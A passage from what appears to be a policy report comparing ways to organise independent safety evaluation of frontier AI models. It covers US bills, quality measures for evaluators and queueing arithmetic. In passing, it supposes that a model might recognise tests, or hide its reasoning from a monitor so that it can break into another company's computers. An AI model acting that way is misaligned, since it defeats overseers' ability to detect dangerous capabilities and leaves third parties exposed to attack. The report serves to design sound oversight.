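One reason is that nobody has settled how to measure the danger. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is losing control of AI. Companies don't usually make standard safety claims that an outsider could cleanly prove or disprove. They do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

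Apollo Research wants evaluators to build their work around specific safety claims by the developer and try to disprove them. "We monitor our agents carefully" is too vague to test, but an embedded team could check a claim like "Our monitors read at least 99% of agents' actions within an hour" against the records. That check might have exposed the flaw that METR's employee found at Anthropic. Developers might claim only what they know they can prove, so evaluators also need a say in which claims developers have to make.

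Before signing an access agreement, the evaluator should be able to name, for each record or system, a claim that the access would help test and a result that would count against the claim. If no possible result would change the evaluator's conclusion, the access adds very little.

### Quality measures to publish beside turnaround time

None of these checks is reliable enough to use alone. A planner could ask every evaluator to publish a few figures each year, with the number of cases behind each:

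| Measure | What to publish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Number planted and number caught, by risk area | The flaws may be too easy or look fake |
| Shared cases | Each evaluator's conclusion and main reasons | All the evaluators may have missed the same thing |
| Later surprises | Serious problems within the review's scope that came to light in the following year | Nobody may have looked for them |
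| Developers' responses | Serious findings fixed and retested, fixed but not retested, rejected, or unanswered | Developers may fix the easy problems first |
| Limits of the evidence | Planned tests not finished, and how often the model appeared to recognise a test | A model may recognise tests silently |

The developers' responses depend as much on the developers as on the evaluator, so they shouldn't count against an evaluator when a company ignores its good advice. They are also the easiest figures to start with, because the evaluator already has its list of findings and only needs to ask what happened to each.

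SACHRP warned that boards judged on a few measures may neglect everything else, as schools do when they teach to the test. Similarly, an evaluator judged mainly on planted flaws would get good at finding the kinds of flaws people plant. Changing the flaws every year would reduce this problem but make it harder to compare results from one year to the next.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sharing trends in evaluators' performance only as anonymous totals, while the company and an oversight body get the full findings. Anonymity would make evaluators more willing to report their mistakes, but a planner couldn't use the totals to choose between evaluators. One compromise would be to publish planted-case and shared-case results under each evaluator's name after a trial year, but leave out the confidential details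 of real reviews.

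## Comparing concentrated and distributed evaluation

Quality measures can expose a weak evaluator, but a planner still has to decide how many evaluators to have and how to divide the work among them. One public body could do all the reviews, or a few large evaluators could share them. Many licensed evaluators could compete for them. Or a shared centre could take in every case, set the standards and send each part of a review to specialists in that risk area. Bills now before Congress would push American evaluation towards one or another of these structures.

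### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would do the testing. Anthropic has also written a draft, which it showed to lawmakers privately until Politico published it in October.

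| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, whose approval every release needs | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The regulator | Summary published on 19 November |
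| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A court, for 45 days | Not introduced |

The SAFE AI Act has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, presents it as a minimum standard that leaves states free to set stricter rules. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced according to Targeted News Service, would license models rather than evaluators.

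The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had backers from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes audit and reporting duties that vary with the developer's size. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the original bill would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing. Representative Lori Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in force, but her former Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined it.

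Leaving state laws alone can strain evaluation capacity. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Illinois already requires an annual audit and that California has proposed independent monitors inside AI laboratories. If each state and the federal government insists on its own evaluator, developers will face the duplicate reviews that the single-IRB rules were meant to end, and a small pool of evaluators will do the same work several times. States could avoid this by accepting a federal review of the model and checking only the additional requirements in their own laws.

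Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the draft sets thresholds of 10^25 operations for training and $500 million for revenue.

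Registration lets the government know who the evaluators are. Licensing also lets it reject unqualified evaluators and expel bad ones. Registration proves little on its own, since the US federal register of ethics boards accepted a board that GAO had invented. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects more to the blocking rule, which he thinks could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

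None of these proposals is law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### One public body

A government evaluator could demand access, and no developer could drop it after a bad report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

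*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, nearly all American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and radio devices. It finds that governments tended to do more of the work themselves in concentrated industries and where an audit was "critical". The paper counts an audit as critical if the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. In aviation, officials help develop the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

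Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. They would leave most governance and security audits, along with simple tests through an interface, to private firms under public oversight. But they studied who conducts audits in each industry, not whether the audits worked, so their advice assumes that other industries have mostly ended up with suitable arrangements.

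By one estimate, a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. The estimate comes from scaling staff numbers in other industries to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. Scaling from aviation gives 600 to 900 people, from medical devices 100 to 200, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. That range is too wide to budget from, and revenue is a poor guide to workload because a company can double its sales without training another model.

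A more useful check is to work from the number of reviews. Stein and colleagues think gathering evidence on a single threat may take up to a dozen people. If each review covered one threat and took twelve people a month, the 120 reviews a year in the earlier example would take 1,440 person-months, or 120 full-time staff. If each took two months, they would need 240 staff. Neither figure includes people to build new tests, so "hundreds" of staff seems plausible.

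The biggest objection to concentrating evaluation in a government body is that the government might not hire the staff it needs. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a rule requiring assessment before release is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the federal testing centre. If 30 models a year need approval and the staff can properly review 15, officials must either delay half the releases or approve some after a hurried review, as overloaded ethics boards did. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem, given the speed of AI progress, though a new body would need much of that time to recruit.

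### A few large evaluators

Current policy may produce a handful of dominant evaluators, though hardly anyone advocates this. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the Director of National Intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. With so little time, developers will probably turn to organisations they already know and have vetted.

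There are good reasons to accept concentrated evaluation for a while. Large evaluators can spread the cost of tests over many reviews and keep specialists employed between them. A team that has worked inside several companies can recognise when one company's monitoring is unusually weak. Having two or three large evaluators also gives some protection if one makes a serious mistake, which a single public body cannot offer.

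Large private evaluators can also become too close to the companies they depend on. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, said in November that many safety groups privately agreed with a statement attacking Anthropic but would not sign it for fear of losing relationships or future funding. He named no groups, so it is unclear whether any were evaluators. But evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill, and if there are only two or three of them, nobody else may be able to raise a problem. Mergers could reduce the number further, as they did among independent ethics boards.

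### Many licensed evaluators

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it would create a competitive market. According to Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that legislators cannot write perfect rules for a technology that changes so fast. Competing verifiers could adapt their methods, and the government would hold them accountable for real-world outcomes.

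Brundage and colleagues also want a private industry of auditors, so that society does not rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. They propose tiered certificates for auditors, with endorsements for specialties. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait before working on related audits. Government approval of the standards would give the system legitimacy.

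Freedman's argument is weakest on accountability for outcomes, because a careless review often does no visible harm. A market like this could work much better for accidents common enough to score, such as those caused by faulty code, than for catastrophes that may happen only once or never.

Licensing more evaluators also doesn't create more experts. If 100 qualified people work for ten evaluators and only ten of the 100 can assess biological risks, each evaluator gets one of them on average, and that person has no colleague qualified to check their work. Total fixed costs also rise with the number of evaluators. At the earlier figure of $2 million a year each, ten evaluators doing 120 reviews in total would have fixed costs of about $167,000 per review, compared with about $33,000 if two evaluators did the same 120 reviews.

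### A shared centre with specialists

A shared centre is meant to keep scarce specialists together without having one organisation do everything. It could hold the contracts and secure copies of models, then assign cyberattack tests to one group, biological tests to another and the search for sabotage to a third. Stein and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a public body appoints auditors from a pool according to their expertise. The specialty endorsements proposed by Brundage and colleagues would help a centre choose auditors, and the consortia they recommend could do the same job without a government. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would also assign auditors, although its main purpose is to stop developers from choosing their own.

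Specialist teams can miss dangers that span their fields. Suppose a model hides its reasoning from a monitor so that it can break into another company's computers. The cyberattack team may test only whether it can break in, while the sabotage team tests only whether it deceives its monitors. Each could report a modest risk, and nobody would have tested the two abilities together. Someone at the centre must therefore combine the findings and order further tests, which requires broad technical knowledge as well as administrative skill.

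Even if the centre works with four organisations, each may have a monopoly in its risk area, so losing any of them would stop every full review. The centre would need at least two organisations in each area to avoid this, which may be impossible at first for biological risks.

### Two evaluators and one queue

Queueing arithmetic can show what these structures do to waiting times. Suppose two evaluators can each finish m reviews a month, and a models arrive each month. They could share one queue, so that whoever is free takes the next model. They could divide the models at random and keep separate queues, or both could review every model. The average turnaround times in months are

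shared queue: W = 4m / (4m² − a²)

separate queues: W = 1 / (m − a/2)

both review every model: W = 1 / (m − a) at each evaluator

The last two are the earlier formula for a single team, applied to half the models or all of them. All three keep that formula's assumptions (random arrivals, review lengths that vary widely, nobody giving up) and add that the evaluators are equally fast and can take any case. The table uses m = 1. Its last column gives the time until both evaluators have finished, which is (12 − a/m)/8 times the turnaround at each evaluator.

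| New models a month | Shared queue | Separate queues | Both review: at each | Both review: until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 20 | 28 |
| 1.6 | 2.8 | 5 | Backlog keeps growing | Backlog keeps growing |

At 0.8 models a month, sharing a queue saves about two weeks compared with separate queues, because neither evaluator sits idle while the other has a backlog. The saving grows with the load, to more than two months at 1.6 models a month. Double review adds little delay when the load is low, but is impossible when it is high.

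Double review is meant to catch more hazards. If each evaluator misses a given hazard 30% of the time (p = 0.3), the earlier formula for two AI judges also gives the share that both miss:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two evaluators each miss a hazard in 30% of the models that have it, both will miss it in 9% of those models when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and in 19.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Out of ten models with the hazard, a single evaluator would miss three on average, while a pair would miss about one or two, depending on the correlation. Evaluators who trained together and use the same tests could easily have a correlation of 0.5, though nobody has measured it.

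One longer review of each model may be a better use of the extra work. If the two evaluators shared a queue and spent twice as long on each review, the average turnaround would be 5.6 months instead of seven. If the extra time also cut the miss rate below 19.5%, one long review would be faster and more accurate than two short ones that use similar methods. Double review makes more sense when the second evaluator uses different methods.

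They could also give only some models a second review. At the original load, turnaround at each evaluator would be two months if a quarter of the models got one and 2.5 months if half did. Alternatively, each evaluator could increase its capacity from 1 to 1.4 reviews a month. Both could then review every model, with an average turnaround of 1.7 months at each evaluator, the same as with separate queues. So in this example, double review without longer turnaround needs 40% more capacity, not twice as much.

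Suppose a shared centre splits each review into two half-month parts, one for each specialist. It would finish both parts in an average of 1.2 months, about as fast as a shared queue of generalists. But if one specialist had three-quarters of the work, that part alone would take 1.9 months. A centre therefore needs to keep moving staff and money towards its slowest area.

### What the calculation leaves out

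The miss rates don't include false alarms. If two evaluators each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, independently of each other, 19% of harmless models will receive at least one false flag. When only one evaluator flags a model, somebody has to settle the disagreement, which takes more time and gives the developer a chance to side with the evaluator that cleared its model.

It is harder to give many evaluators secure access than to divide a queue of evaluations among them. With five developers and ten evaluators, giving every evaluator access to every developer takes 50 agreements, compared with five for a single body. Each new evaluator also adds another place where secrets can leak. Stein and colleagues want security clearances for people who examine the internal workings of highly capable models, and a public body can arrange these more easily than a small firm can. A standard agreement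 would reduce the legal work but not the risk of leaks.

A shared queue also saves less time when evaluators have different skills. If a model needs a biology evaluation and the free evaluator knows nothing about biology, the model may have to wait for the other evaluator. A planner could allow for this by calculating a separate queue for each specialty.

Political pressure could do the most damage if a single public body does the evaluating. One official could delay a critical report or use a review to punish a company, and no other evaluator would have the access to contradict it. The executive branch has acted quickly against Anthropic once this year, and Hashim and colleagues call it "capricious". Giving the body a fixed budget and a duty to publish would help. Private evaluators face less pressure from politicians but more from developers, which worries the companies' critics more. In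 a September letter, a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, and to make independent audits mandatory. One signatory, FAR.AI, is an evaluator and could gain work from mandatory audits.

If a dominant evaluator failed, nearly all reviews would be interrupted at once. Suppose two evaluators can together finish two reviews a month, but one provides 90% of that capacity and must close for six months after a security breach. If 0.8 new models arrive each month, a backlog of about 3.6 models would build up, and clearing it would take three months after the evaluator reopened. If the two evaluators were the same size, the one still open could keep up with new models, although waits would lengthen.

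The remaining evaluators can keep up only if

largest evaluator's share of capacity < 1 − utilisation

At 40% utilisation, the largest evaluator can safely have up to 60% of the capacity. At 80%, its share has to stay below 20%, which would require at least six evaluators of equal size. A concentrated system therefore needs more spare capacity than a distributed one to handle the same workload after losing its largest evaluator.

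Letting developers choose among evaluators can reverse the benefit of having more than one. If two evaluators make independent errors, a hazardous model that must pass both gets through 9% of the time. If the developer can shop around, as drug sponsors can among ethics boards, and needs only one approval, the model gets through 51% of the time. When the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the model gets through 19.5% of the time if it must pass both and 40.5% if the developer can shop around. A planner should therefore decide who assigns evaluators before adding more of them.

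### Choosing a structure and noticing when it fails

| Structure | Better choice when | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| One public body | There are few developers, the dangers are severe, and tests need classified information or access to a model's internal workings | Posts stay vacant, approvals speed up without new staff, or reports appear late after officials object |
| A few large evaluators | Reviews must start soon, and few organisations have the skills or the developers' trust | One evaluator's share grows past what the others could absorb, or evaluators stop criticising companies publicly |
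| Many licensed evaluators | Tests are standardised, cases are numerous, and mistakes show up soon enough to punish | Staff hours per review fall as prices do, or developers switch evaluators after bad reports |
| Shared centre with specialists | Most models need several kinds of expertise, and at least two groups can provide each kind | The same specialty delays every review, or incidents involve combinations that no team tested |

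The conditions differ by type of review as well as by country, so one country could reasonably use several structures. A public body could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, while licensed firms check that a developer follows its written security procedures. Combining structures loses some of the efficiency of a shared queue, but the loss is small when there is spare capacity.

The structure can also change over time. Stein and colleagues found that in medical devices, aviation and several other fields, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information. They could then write more standardised guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. AI evaluation could follow the same path, starting with a public body or a few large evaluators and licensing more as tests become routine. It would be sensible to hand over a test once several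 evaluators, given the same model and the same access, reach the same findings and catch most of the flaws planted in the model.
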